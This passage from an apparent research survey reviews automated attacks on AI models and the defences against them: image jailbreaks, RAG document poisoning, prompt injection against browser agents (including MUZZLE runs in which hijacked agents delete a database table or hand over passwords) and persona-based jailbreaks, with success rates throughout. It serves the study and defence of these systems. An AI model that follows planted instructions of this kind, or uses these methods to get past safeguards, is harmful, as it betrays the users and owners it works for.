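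MemJack chose a goal to suit each photograph and counted any unsafe reply as a success. Its 71.48% success rate is therefore the share of photographs that led to an unsafe reply, and it can't be compared directly with a success rate on requests fixed in advance. The 20-round limit also doesn't count the attacker's practice on other photographs. Removing the attacker's memory cut its success rate on a sample of 100 photographs from 72% to 38%.

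The team also ran older attacks on Qwen3-VL-Plus, with 160 harmful requests and 20 queries for each. IDEATOR succeeded on 15 requests (9.38%), compared with 94% on MiniGPT-4, and FigStep reached 10.62%. The model was still vulnerable to other attacks. MemJack reached 85.62%, and even PAIR, which changes only the text, reached 51.25%. The requests and the judge differed from those in the original IDEATOR experiment, and researchers seldom tune a rival's method as carefully as their own. Even so, a gap this large suggests that much of IDEATOR's original success came from attacking a weak model.

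The results of replaying saved attacks also depend on the target. The table below covers two sets of saved attacks, one from a public benchmark that IDEATOR's developers built with their method and the other made up of MemJack's successful attacks on Qwen3-VL-Plus.

| Target | 916 IDEATOR attacks | 3,574 MemJack attacks |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.6 (older open model) | 52.73% | 43.73% |
| Mistral-Medium-3 | 27.40% | 49.69% |
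| Gemini-3-Flash | 4.37% | 14.55% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 1.64% | 61.78% |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 0.22% | 2.69% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 0.22% | 0.25% |

The IDEATOR attacks are probably the easier part of the benchmark, since both have the same number of items. MiniGPT-4 produced that part by attacking LLaVA-1.5, and the developers kept only the attacks that worked, so a high success rate against the closely related LLaVA-v1.6 is unsurprising. A stronger attacker produced the harder part, and those attacks still succeeded 46.31% of the time against GPT-4o and 19.65% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet in early 2025.

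All of MemJack's attacks had worked once on Qwen3-VL-Plus, but only 61.78% worked again, so a single recorded success is weak evidence that an attack is reliable.

The near-zero rows also don't prove that the newest models resist image attacks, because a replay can't adapt. MemJack's saved attacks succeeded 14.55% of the time against Gemini-3-Flash, while a live run on 100 photographs succeeded on 35%. Chen and colleagues report no live runs against GPT-5-Mini or Claude-Haiku-4.5, both small models that their makers have since superseded.

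### Image attacks on the same targets

These studies differ in goals, judges and budgets, which makes it hard to tell which kind of image is most effective. *REDPHYS* (Lou, Zheng and Zhao, 2026) tests 12 attacks on the same 13 models, using the same 832 questions about physical scenes, such as what a car should do next or whether a robot has finished its task. An attack counts as successful when the model answers wrongly, so the results do not measure harmful content.

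For each question, a model chose a plausible wrong answer, and an image generator drew a scene in which that answer would be true. The gradient attacks nudged the original picture towards this false scene, while the text attacks stated the wrong answer. The researchers prepared each attack once, without querying the target. The table shows the average error rate across all 13 models for some of the attacks.

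| Attack | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| None | 32.9% |
| Pixel changes within one part of the picture | 33.0% |
| Visible blend of the original with the false scene | 44.8% |
| Gradient changes to the whole picture (FOA-Attack) | 48.1% |
| Extra picture containing misleading text (FigStep) | 49.4% |
| Pixel changes from a pretrained network (AnyAttack) | 49.9% |
| Gradient changes guided by captions (Chain-of-Attack) | 54.6% |
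| Misleading instruction in the text prompt | 64.8% |

The models got about a third of the questions wrong even without an attack, so a success rate of 33.0% means the attack had practically no effect. The visible blend, which involves no optimisation, is the more demanding baseline. Compared with it, misleading text in an image added 4.6 points and the best gradient attack added 9.8. A plain instruction in the user's message added 20. An attacker who can write that message has little reason to use images, which matter more when the attacker controls only the model's visual input.

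Results for one defence, BlueSuffix, which rewrites suspicious text and cleans up images, support the idea that pictures are a separate route of attack. Across the nine models tested, it reduced errors caused by the misleading instruction from 65.6% to 43.9%, but errors caused by the same kind of text inside a picture rose slightly, from 49.1% to 50.8%. Larger models also had little extra protection. In Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, the misleading instruction worked about equally well on the models with 9 billion and 122 billion parameters, although the larger one answered more questions correctly without an attack (72.8% versus 68.9%).

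The comparison leaves out attacks like IDEATOR's, in which the target sees a completely new scene. Lou and colleagues also switched off explicit reasoning in every model. Models might do better if they used it to compare the instruction with the scene, but the experiment didn't test this.

### Images inside an agent's work

OpenAI's GPT-Red project also put prompt injections into images. Wallace and colleagues gave the attacker access to an OpenAI image generator and required it to submit a finished image. The attacker could revise the image's layout and text before submitting it.

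In one type of training task, the target operates a computer by looking at screenshots, and the attacker can change only a predetermined region, such as a banner advertisement or a block of comments. In the other, the target searches the web or retrieves documents, and the attacker adds an image to the results or replaces one. A replacement image must keep the facts, labels and values that the user's request depends on. In one example, the attacker generated a realistic receipt from the coffee supplier named in the task, with a web address for stealing data printed on it as if it were a normal part of the receipt.

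Requiring the task to remain solvable keeps the test meaningful. Otherwise, an attacker could replace the receipt with a page of instructions, and the target would fail at the user's task because the figures were gone. A real user would also notice such a replacement sooner. None of the other image experiments here has a comparable rule, so these designs are the most realistic in the group.

Image attacks also have the least published evidence. Wallace et al. give no separate success rate for them and note that GPT-Red trained less on images than on text injections. Its headline results therefore can't be used to judge how well current models resist malicious images.

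### When the target makes the picture

In an attack on a text-to-image model, the attacker writes text and the harm appears in the image the model generates. A filter that checks only the prompt will miss a description that sounds harmless but produces a gory or sexual image. *Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models* (Ma, Han and colleagues, 2026) presents AdvPIE, a system built to find such prompts.

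The attacker, a 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA, starts from a safe prompt and revises it over 20 rounds. The target draws three images each time. A second model, Gemma3-4B, scores the harmfulness of the prompt and the images, and AdvPIE combines the scores:

s = 0.8 × (harm in the image) − 0.2 × (harm in the prompt).

It assigns this score to every token in the prompt and keeps a running average for each token. Tokens with a high average become more likely in the next prompt, which steers the attacker towards wording that has worked before without changing its weights. The increase shrinks as a token recurs, which discourages the attacker from repeating the same words. An attack counts as a success if OpenAI's moderation tool passes the prompt and a judge flags at least one of the three images.

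Against FLUX, an open image generator, the success rate was 58.71% with Gemma3-4B as the final judge, 49.64% with LLaVA Guard and 1.21% with Google's SafeSearch. SafeSearch mainly detects adult and violent content, so it was bound to miss some categories of harm. Gemma3-4B may have counted too many successes, because its scores also steered the attacker, which could have learned to produce images that this particular model rates as harmful.

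Three trained annotators checked 220 prompt-image pairs for each method and target. On FLUX, a majority judged the prompt harmless and the image harmful in 11% of AdvPIE's pairs. All three did so in 2%, and at least one did in 37%. The annotators' test was stricter because they also had to find the prompt harmless, and they judged individual pairs rather than the worst of three images. This may explain part of the fivefold gap, but probably not all of it. AdvPIE still beat the three older methods, the best of which reached 5.5% by majority vote, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the percentages.

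Ma and colleagues also tested one commercial service, the Stable Diffusion API, with its own filters in place. The success rate was 50.45% when measured with Gemma3-4B and 1.15% when measured with SafeSearch. The annotators rated only images from the four open models, so the commercial service's success rate by human judgment is unknown.

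## Experiments with generated documents and web pages

Language models often read text that neither their users nor their developers wrote. Many AI search engines and customer service chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program called a retriever searches a large collection for the few passages that best match the user's question, usually by comparing embeddings. The model then receives those passages along with the question. An agent fetches text itself when it opens an email, a file or a web page during a task. In both cases, anyone who can add to the text the model reads can attack it indirectly, as the job applicant did with the hidden line in a CV.

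### Two tests for a planted document

A planted document has to pass two tests. The model must receive it, because the retriever picks it or the agent opens it, and it must then change the model's answer or action. The chance of overall success is therefore a product:

P(success) = P(read) × P(effect, once read).

Suppose a retriever picks a fake product review for 60 of 100 questions, and the model repeats the review's false claim in 30 of those 60 cases. The attack's overall success rate is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The attacker could raise the retrieval rate to 0.9 by rewriting the review to match the questions more closely. But if the rewrite makes the claim less convincing, and the model repeats it in only 20% of the cases where the review is retrieved, the overall success rate falls to 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18.

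In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) designed an attack around these two tests. They took 100 factual questions and chose a wrong answer for each, for example that Tim Cook runs OpenAI. GPT-4 wrote a passage of about 30 words supporting the wrong answer, and tried again if a model that read the passage still gave a different answer. On average, it needed about two tries. To get the passage retrieved, the researchers put the question at the start of it. They planted five passages per question among 2.7 million from Wikipedia, and the retriever returned the top five matches. The attacker could not see the collection, the retriever or the target.

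Their comparison with simpler attacks separates the two tests. The target here was Google's PaLM 2.

| Planted text | Planted share of the retrieved passages | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100% | 3% |
| The false passage alone | 48% | 69% |
| An instruction to give the wrong answer, with the question in it | 73% | 62% |
| The question, then the false passage | 96% | 97% |

In the second row, 69% can exceed 48% because one planted passage out of five can be enough for the attack to succeed. P(read) is therefore the chance that at least one of them reaches the model. Copying the question isn't always necessary. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, the false passages succeeded every time without it.

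These rates count any reply that contains the wrong answer. When the researchers read the replies themselves, the rate for GPT-4 as the target fell from 97% to 92%, so the automatic count was only slightly too high.

### Using the displayed sources as feedback

PoisonedRAG writes its passages once and gets no feedback on whether the retriever picked them. Many RAG products show users a list of sources, and *CtrlRAG* (Sui, Yuan and colleagues, 2026; first posted in 2025) uses that list to improve the false document. A language model writes the first version. The attacker plants it, asks the question and notes where the document appears in the list. The attacker then tests each word by planting a copy without that word. If the copy ranks at least as high, the word is replaceable, and a small language model suggests substitutes that fit the sentence. The attacker keeps the highest-ranked version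 that still contains the false claim.

With five planted documents per question, CtrlRAG succeeded against GPT-4o on 90% of questions from MS MARCO, a collection of millions of web passages. PoisonedRAG reached 60% in the same test. When the attacker could see the sources but not their order, CtrlRAG's rate dropped to 64%, so most of its advantage over PoisonedRAG depended on seeing their order.

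The second test was harder to pass when the target had already learned the answer in training. Against Claude 3.5, CtrlRAG succeeded on 88% of the MS MARCO questions but only 48% of those from Natural Questions, a set based on Wikipedia. Claude sometimes answered correctly even when every retrieved document was false. Sui and colleagues suggest that the success rates differ because models recall the numerical facts in many MS MARCO questions less well.

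They then tried several defences on GPT-4o and MS MARCO.

| Defence | Attack success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Remove duplicate passages | 90% | 100% |
| Remove unnatural-looking text | 68% | 100% |
| Reword the question before searching | 54% | 100% |
| Retrieve more passages | 40% | 97.5% |
| Check passages against the model's own memory | 14% | 76.7% |
| Retrieve more passages only when memory and documents disagree | 12% | 95.5% |

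The last row is the team's own defence. The model answers once from memory and once from the documents. If the answers differ, the system retrieves more passages and tries again, up to a fixed number of rounds. The paper gives the attack success rate against this defence as 12% in one place and 14% in another. The defence looks like the best compromise, but it relies on accurate passages outnumbering false ones. Zou and colleagues found that retrieving more passages helps less when the attacker plants more. With 50 retrieved passages and only five planted ones, their attack still succeeded on 41% of HotpotQA questions.

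### Documents that avoid the obvious clues

PoisonedRAG gets its passages retrieved by repeating the user's question almost word for word. Legitimate documents rarely do this, so the passages are easy to detect. *CamoDocs* (Jung, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested a filter that removes passages with this repetition, and the older attacks then succeeded less than 12% of the time on every model and question set.

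Their own attack leaves the question out of the planted documents. A language model writes honest and false drafts on the topic, and a program cuts them into pieces and pairs each honest piece with a false one. The program then replaces some words in the honest half so that the planted documents' embeddings spread out, since some defences look for tight clusters. It chooses the words using a public embedding model as a stand-in for the target's retriever. A second filter favours replacements that read more naturally, although the result can still look odd.

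Each trial planted ten documents for each of 100 questions, 1,000 in total, among the 5.2 million passages of the HotpotQA collection. The table shows success rates against GPT-5.4-mini. It includes CorruptRAG, the attack from *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), which plants only one text per question.

| Defence | PoisonedRAG | CorruptRAG | CamoDocs |
|---|---|---|---|
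| Remove passages that repeat the question | 9.2% | 5.9% | 75.5% |
| Answer from separate groups of passages, then vote | 60.4% | 15.2% | 69.4% |
| Answer from each passage alone, then combine (RobustRAG) | 52.4% | 31.8% | 61.3% |
| Remove statistical outliers | 62.2% | 56.4% | 75.7% |
| Ask a model to flag malicious passages | 62.8% | 75.2% | 70.0% |
| Re-rank passages with a second relevance model | 61.3% | 82.4% | 56.8% |
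| Remove tight clusters and passages that contradict the model's memory (TrustRAG) | 5.6% | 19.4% | 23.9% |
| Average | 44.8% | 40.9% | 61.8% |

The average is a poor guide to the risk because it counts every defence equally, whereas a real defender would choose a good one. The lowest figure in each column is more relevant, and CamoDocs still leads there, with 23.9% against 5.9% and 5.6%. Its lead on average did not hold on Natural Questions and MS MARCO, where it averaged below PoisonedRAG for all three open models tested, probably because documents without the question are less likely to be retrieved. Jung and colleagues tested the two commercial models, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, only on HotpotQA.

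Planting more documents can make an attack less successful. Against Llama-3.1-8B protected by TrustRAG, CorruptRAG succeeded 30.0% of the time with one document per question and 8.3% with ten, because the ten formed a cluster that TrustRAG could detect.

TrustRAG can greatly reduce accuracy even when there is no attack. Jung and colleagues tested it without an attack on NeoQA, whose questions are about invented news events that no model could remember. TrustRAG discarded 91% of the retrieved passages, and accuracy fell from 29.1% to 5.8%, close to the 3.3% that a model scored with no documents. On HotpotQA, the same defence lowered accuracy only from 49.1% to 43.7%, since the model already knew many of the answers. Older question sets can therefore understate how much a defence would reduce accuracy in a product that people use for information the model lacks.

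Levi (2026), in *Towards Unsupervised Adversarial Document Detection in Retrieval Augmented Generation Systems*, had the model summarise the retrieved passages, then used a statistical test to check whether the summary, or the model's uncertainty while writing it, differed from what clean passages produce. The defender doesn't need to know which question the attacker is targeting. The detector caught 2,010 of 2,496 sets of passages containing PoisonedRAG texts (81%). This rate is hard to interpret because the detector compared each set with clean passages on the same question, which a defender may not have, and the study was too small to measure false alarms properly.

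### Documents that raise the running costs

A planted document can do harm even if the answer stays correct. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Cost Attacks for Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, trained an attacker to write documents that make the target produce far more tokens, which the service's owner has to pay for. The attacker was Llama-3.1-8B, and its reward was

R = retrieved × (stealth + 0.3) × (tokens with the document ÷ tokens without it).

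The first term is 1 or 0, so a document that the retriever ignores scores zero. The stealth score is at most 1, with half for keeping the original answer and half for leaving no sign of manipulation in the reply. The team tried documents containing a difficult puzzle, documents that contradict the honest sources, and documents for which the attacker chose its own approach. Contradictions usually increased computation most, because the target did extra reasoning to decide which source to use.

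To report the overall effect, Liu and colleagues adapted the two-test formula. A document that isn't retrieved leaves the cost unchanged, so

average cost ratio = P(read) × (cost ratio once read) + (1 − P(read)) × 1.

Against GPT-5, the retriever picked the best attacker's documents 85% of the time, and the average cost ratio was 13.12. Solving the equation gives a ratio of about 15.3 for the questions where GPT-5 read the document. The same attacker raised costs on the other three targets by factors of only 1.9 to 2.5.

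The paper's abstract reports token use rising up to 13.12 times, a success rate above 90% and no damage to the answers, but these results don't all come from the same experiment. On GPT-5, the document was retrieved and the original answer was preserved for 64% of questions, or about three-quarters of those where the document was read. Only about a quarter of the replies in those cases showed no visible signs of manipulation. The attack can clearly be expensive for the owner of a reasoning model, but it was neither reliable nor well hidden when it was most expensive.

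### AgentDojo: scoring the task as well as the attack

A planted document can change what an agent does as well as what it writes. The standard test design comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues published in 2024. It simulates an office workspace, a team chat, a travel agency and a bank. The agent receives a user task, such as paying a bill, and tools for reading and changing the simulated data. Some of that data, such as an email or an invoice, contains slots for the attacker's text. AgentDojo's own attacks are mostly handwritten templates, but an attacker model can write the text instead.

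The benchmark has 97 user tasks, and pairing each with every attacker goal in the same setting gives 629 test cases. After each run, a program checks the simulated data to see, for example, whether a bill was paid and whether money also went to the attacker, so it doesn't have to judge the agent's wording. The results include the rates at which agents complete tasks without an attack, complete tasks under attack, and carry out the attacker's goal.

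All three are necessary because an agent can resist attacks simply by doing little. Suppose one agent completes 80 of 100 tasks and falls for 20 attacks, while another completes 10 and falls for 2. The second is ten times safer by attack success alone, but it completes too few tasks to be useful. An agent that ignores every email avoids malicious instructions in them, but it also can't answer legitimate messages. A weak agent may also try to obey the attacker and fail. TrustRAG's results on NeoQA show the same problem in a system that only answers questions.

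### MUZZLE: finding the place as well as the words

AgentDojo fixes in advance the slots where the attacker's text goes. On a real website, the attacker also has to work out where to put the text. *MUZZLE* (Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues, 2026) automates this step for agents that control a web browser. Its test sites were working copies of a code-hosting service, a forum, a classified-ads site and a database manager, all isolated from the internet.

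MUZZLE first runs the agent on an ordinary task and records what it reads and does. One model condenses the record, and another ranks the parts of each page by how likely the agent is to see them and how easily an ordinary user could write there. MUZZLE also gives the agent the attacker's goal as a normal task, to learn which steps the goal requires. It then puts a placeholder in the top-ranked spot and runs the original task again to see where the placeholder appears in the model's input. A version of PAIR revises the attack text in that context. Finally, MUZZLE plants the finished text and runs the whole task.

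If the attack fails, a judge decides which of the two tests it failed. If the text never reached the model or was cut off, MUZZLE tries another spot. If the model read the text but continued its task, MUZZLE rewrites the text. On the forum, new posts failed the first test because other posts soon buried them, so replies to existing posts worked better.

Syros and colleagues ran each combination of agent and goal five times. They counted how often the agent adopted the attacker's goal and how often it completed that goal. The table gives the combined results for three goals on each site.

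| Site | Model and agent software | Runs | Goal adopted | Goal completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum | GPT-4o, BrowserUse | 15 | 12 | 7 |
| Forum | GPT-4.1, BrowserUse | 15 | 10 | 10 |
| Forum | Qwen3-VL-32B, BrowserUse | 15 | 9 | 9 |
| Code hosting | GPT-4o, BrowserUse | 15 | 11 | 3 |
| Code hosting | GPT-4o, Agent-E | 15 | 9 | 7 |

GPT-4o adopted the attacker's goal most often on the forum but sometimes returned to the user's task before doing the damage, especially when the damage was irreversible. GPT-4.1 and Qwen always carried out the attack once they had adopted its goal. The agent software also affected the results. Agent-E has one component that plans and another that operates the browser. The planner receives only a report of whether each step succeeded, so it can't detect when an attack has taken over the browser component. These differences are only suggestive because there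 were so few runs.

The paper's main result is 44 new attacks. This figure counts successful runs out of 100, so several of the attacks pursue the same goal on the same site. The most worrying ones crossed from one site to another. In two of five runs, a reply on the classified-ads site led the agent to log in to the database manager with stored credentials and delete a table. In four of another five runs, the agent entered the user's password on a fake verification page.

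In a small experiment on the code-hosting site, both the placement and the wording of the injected text mattered. The attacker's goal was to add an unauthorised collaborator, and each version had five runs with no retries. The optimised text achieved nothing in a randomly chosen part of the page or in an issue's title, where it exceeded the length limit. A plain instruction and a fixed template achieved nothing in the spot MUZZLE had chosen. In that same spot, the optimised text made the agent adopt the goal in three runs and complete it in two.

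Syros and colleagues also report that MUZZLE succeeded in 26 of 30 runs (86.7%), compared with 20% for handwritten templates from WASP, an earlier benchmark. But they ran this comparison only on goals that MUZZLE had already achieved, so it measures how repeatable MUZZLE's attacks are. The 44 successes in 100 runs better indicate how often MUZZLE finds a successful attack. *Conartist* (2026) has since adapted MUZZLE as a baseline for agents that operate a computer, with a limit of three attempts per case.

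### How realistic the assumptions are

All these attacks assume that the attacker can plant text. This is easy on a forum and plausible on Wikipedia, where an attacker could maliciously edit at least 6.5% of articles, according to earlier research that Zou and colleagues cite. It is much harder in a company's private collection if someone reviews each addition. Syros and colleagues mention a real attack on coding agents through the title of a GitHub issue.

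Some of the methods require the attacker to plant text more than once. CtrlRAG plants a new copy for every word it tests and checks the ranking each time. In an experiment the collection updates at once, but a public search engine may take much longer to index an edit. MUZZLE records the traffic between the agent and its model while it searches for an attack, so the attacker needs a copy of the agent to practise on, but only an ordinary account to use the finished attack.

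The attack often succeeds even when the attacker doesn't know the user's exact question. When Zou and colleagues reworded the questions after planting their passages, success fell only from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions and from 91% to 79% on MS MARCO. It fell further, to 72% and 52%, when the target was an agent that wrote its own searches. But the attacker does have to guess the subject. Of 1,000 questions that the attack didn't target, only 0.3% retrieved a planted passage, and none of the answers changed. A single false passage therefore threatens people who ask about one particular subject. MUZZLE's results are narrower still, because it refines its attacks on the same user task that it later targets.

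The agents in MUZZLE's main tests had no dedicated protection against prompt injection. Syros and colleagues later ran nine detectors over saved browser pages to see what a filter outside the model would have caught. One flagged 89.5% of the pages with injections but also 98.2% of the clean ones. The best of the others, DataSentinel, caught 32.2% with a false alarm rate of 5.5%. Ordinary page content seems to hide the attack from some detectors. Llama Guard 4 flagged 59.5% of the injections on their own but only 14.3% of the pages containing them. The researchers recommend requiring the user to confirm any deletion or change of account details. This might have stopped many more attacks than the filters, but they didn't test it.

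## Experiments with generated personas

A persona is a description of a person, usually invented, for a model to imitate. The attacker model can adopt a persona itself, so that a request seems to come from a worried parent or a campaign consultant. It can also prompt the target to play a character who would answer a question the target normally refuses.

### Asking the target to play a character

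*Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation* (Shah, Feuillade-Montixi and colleagues, 2023) automated the role-playing attack. A person first picks a category of harm, such as disinformation. The attacker model then writes a question in that category that the target would refuse, invents a character who would answer it (an "Aggressive Propagandist", for example), and writes a prompt telling the target to play that character.

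GPT-4 was the attacker, target and judge. For each of 43 categories, it wrote one question, five personas and three prompts per persona, then replied to each prompt three times, giving 1,935 replies in all. It labelled 42.48% of these replies harmful, compared with 0.23% when the target received the question without a persona. The same prompts also worked on Claude 2 (61.03% harmful) and the open model Vicuna-33B (35.92%). Each category cost less than $3 and took under ten minutes.

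The researchers checked the judge against 300 replies they had labelled by hand. Of the replies it flagged, 91% were harmful, but it missed about a third of the harmful ones. If those error rates held throughout, GPT-4's true rate of harmful replies would be nearer 59%. The attack did best on xenophobia (96.30%), disinformation (82.96%) and sexism (80.74%), where staying in character is enough to produce harmful text. For harder goals, including instructions for making drugs, a person edited the attacker's drafts and continued the conversation with the target. That took 10 to 30 minutes, compared with one to four hours for an attack written entirely by hand.

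Later experiments suggest a persona does little by itself. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts*, started with 35 characters from novels and films and had a language model blend and rewrite them over 40 generations, keeping the personas that led to the fewest refusals. The table shows how GPT-4o responded to 520 harmful requests, with GPT-4o-mini judging harm. PAP is the persuasion attack described earlier.

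| Attack | Refused | Judged harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 99.2% | 3.7% |
| Evolved persona | 0.8% | 4.4% |
| PAP | 57.7% | 54.6% |
| Evolved persona and PAP | 0.8% | 71.2% |

The search had selected personas for low refusal rates, and the persona it found almost eliminated refusals. But the target deflected the requests instead and hardly ever gave harmful help. Counting every non-refusal as a success would have given a success rate of about 99%. The persona did make PAP more effective.

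*The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) found a similar pattern after splitting role-play attacks into a persona, a scenario and a suffix (text added to the end of the request). On three open models, adding only the persona to a plain request raised harmful compliance by 3.7 percentage points. Adding it to a request that already had a scenario and a suffix raised compliance by 14.4 points, from 65.8% to 80.2%. The effect also depends on the target and the attack. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) tried 15 role prompts in a setting where attacks succeeded 14% of the time without one. Depending on the role, the success rate fell by as much as 10 points or rose by as much as 50.

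Shah and colleagues' personas were probably more effective because the attacker designed each one for a specific harmful question. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, reused those attacks on three newer open models and got harmful replies 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the questions alone. They also recorded the models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text, while the models played hundreds of characters. In each model they found a direction v that separates the usual helpful assistant from the average of the other characters. Their defence limits how far the activations h can move away from the assistant:

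h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here ⟨h, v⟩ measures how assistant-like the model's current state is. The formula raises this value to the threshold τ if it is lower and otherwise leaves it unchanged. In tests on two of the models, this cut harmful replies by nearly 60% without reducing overall performance on four ability benchmarks. Leaving the assistant role isn't harmful in itself, though. The angel and demon personas were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

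### Writing the attack in character

*Persona Teaming* (Deng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gave the persona to the attacker instead. The team, from Carnegie Mellon University and Apple, built on RainbowPlus, a later version of Rainbow Teaming's grid search. In each round, the algorithm took one of up to 150 harmful requests from HarmBench as a seed prompt, and the attacker rewrote it ten times to suit a risk category, an attack style and the persona. GPT-4o was the attacker, target and judge, and each setting ran for 200 rounds, or 2,000 attacks.

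The researchers wrote four personas themselves. Two were "experts", a political strategist and a historical revisionist, described by their jobs, skills and motives. The other two were ordinary users, a stay-at-home mother and a yoga instructor, described by details such as age, ethnicity, city, religion and wealth.

In other settings, a model generated a new persona to suit each seed. It then scored the new and current personas from 0 to 1 on how well they fit the seed, and the new one replaced the current one if it scored at least as high. One generated persona was a "media manipulator", so "expert" here means someone skilled at misuse, not a professional tester.

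*PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to five more targets from the GPT, Qwen and Gemini families, none of them among today's leading models. The six-target averages below include the original GPT-4o results. Word variety is higher when prompts share fewer words.

| Persona added to RainbowPlus | Success on GPT-4o | Average success, six targets | Average word variety, six targets |
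|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 15.3% | 0.59 |
| Political strategist | 18% | 21.0% | 0.55 |
| Historical revisionist | 28% | 25.7% | 0.58 |
| Stay-at-home mother | 13% | 14.3% | 0.57 |
| Yoga instructor | 13% | 13.3% | 0.63 |
| Generated experts | 23% | 22.3% | 0.63 |
| Generated ordinary users | 15% | 16.0% | 0.67 |

The 2025 paper's abstract reports an improvement of up to 144.1% in attack success rate. This is the relative gain from the historical revisionist persona on GPT-4o, where the rate rose from 11% to 28%, or 17 percentage points. (The rounded rates give 155%, so the published figure presumably comes from unrounded ones.) Across all six targets, its relative gain was 68%. The mother and yoga instructor personas helped slightly on GPT-4o but did worse on average than using no persona.

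The generated experts doubled the success rate per attempt on GPT-4o, but the share of rounds with at least one success rose only from 44% to 47%. Most of their extra successes therefore came in rounds where another attempt also worked. With the historical revisionist, the share was 78%.

The team also designed a measure of how personas move prompts away from their seeds. For each successful prompt, they subtracted the seed's embedding from the prompt's:

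d = E(successful prompt) − E(seed)

The score is the average distance between these vectors d, taken over all pairs of successful prompts. A companion score replaces the seed with the most similar prompt that failed, to isolate the change that made the attack work. Both scores are called mutation distances, but they measure how much the changes differ from one another rather than how large they are. If two prompts each moved by (3, 4), a distance of 5 units, the score would be 0, but if one of them had moved by (−3, −4) instead, it would be 10. On GPT-4o, the seed-based score was 1.65 without a persona, 1.66 with either handwritten expert and 1.85 with the mother. These differences are modest given a spread of about 0.25 within each setting.

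I would expect a historian's advantage to come from knowing history, but the successful prompts point to a simpler trick.

 

Deng and colleagues attribute the revisionist's success to moving requests into earlier eras, which RainbowPlus already did in one of its attack styles. The mother is a 34-year-old from Austin, Texas, but the words most typical of her successful prompts also include references to earlier eras, such as "prohibition", "1920s" and "great depression", alongside "homemade" and "mom discreetly". No setting gave the attacker an equally detailed description of something other than a person, so any extra context might have worked equally well.

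The success rates also depend on a judge that nobody checked against human ratings. In one attack that it counted as a success, the mother asked how to argue for keeping a gun at home despite legal restrictions. Many people would consider an answer to that question ordinary political advocacy.

### Letting people write the personas

In the 2026 study, Deng and colleagues also recruited 11 industry practitioners who evaluate and red-team generative models, and watched them work in three sessions. Participants spent about ten minutes rewriting three seed prompts by hand, then another ten minutes using Rainbow Teaming's menu of risk categories and attack styles. In the last half hour, they wrote their own personas, had a model rewrite seed prompts in character, and edited the results with optional suggestions from the model.

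All but one participant based a persona on themselves, usually mentioning hobbies and background. When they wrote about someone else, they focused on skills and expertise. Writing in the first person made them more reluctant to pursue harmful content. One participant explained, "Writing 'I' felt too close and I kept pulling back." An invented character may make the work easier on testers, but it moves the test further from their own experience.

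Participants who edited more of the generated prompts had more successful attacks (a correlation of 0.79), while those who wrote more personas had fewer (−0.68). One participant wrote four personas, made nine edits and succeeded four times. Another wrote the most personas, made three edits and never succeeded. These correlations are very uncertain because there were only 11 participants. Writing personas also left less time for editing, and each edit was another attempt at the target.

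All the participants were surprised by prompts generated from their own personas, and several valued the model's suggestions even when they didn't follow them. But everyone did the sessions in the same order and had already practised for 20 minutes by the persona session, so the study can't show that personas work better than the menu or plain rewriting.

### Whether a generated persona resembles real people

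One participant said that most of the generated prompts sounded like an outsider describing a group rather than a member of it. Deng and colleagues do not claim realism in either paper, and they did not compare their personas' attacks with those of real people who fit the descriptions. The closest evidence comes from customer service, where developers often test an agent by having a language model play the customer.

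Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 models play the customer in the same 165 tasks. The models were too polite, too uniform and too helpful. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people, and 1.0% of its messages were short, compared with 29.0% of people's. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. On a 100-point scale of similarity to people, the best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 against one another. More capable models were not reliably more realistic.

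The team wrote a persona prompt based on their findings and tested it with GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks. Some of the model's habits became more human, but the overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

Simulated users also represent some groups worse than others. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 shopping tasks. They grouped the tasks by difficulty and calculated

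error = Σ wᵢ |human success rateᵢ − simulated success rateᵢ|,

where wᵢ is the share of human attempts at difficulty level i. Among participants aged 18 to 34, the error was 13.0 points for White Americans who speak Standard American English, 15.6 for Kenyans, 17.6 for Nigerians, and 18.9 for both Indians and Black Americans who speak African American Vernacular English. Some error is inevitable, because the team sorted the tasks by the results of only five simulated runs each, and a rerun would differ too. That doesn't explain the differences between groups, which all had the same simulated results. Changing only the model that played the customer, on the full set of 115 shopping tasks, moved the agent's success rate by up to 9 points.

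These participants were customers with assigned tasks, not attackers, so the percentages don't apply to red teaming, but the same habits may well appear there because the same kinds of model write the attacks. An attacker that writes long, polite, complete messages will rarely test how a target handles messages that are terse, angry, or in a dialect the attacker imitates badly.

When a persona includes race or gender, models often use stereotypes. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) found that models playing Black characters tended to describe themselves in terms of resilience, while characters from non-White groups in general focused on heritage and culture. *Stereotypically Yours* (Wang and Shi, 2026), an audit of AI companions, found that Asian-coded male personas scored higher for submissiveness than White ones. In open-weight models, Black, Hispanic and Indigenous male personas scored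 higher for aggression. *The Impostor is Among Us* (2025) compared ten generated personas with ten written by people. Participants could tell them apart, and rated the generated ones clearer and more consistent but more stereotypical.

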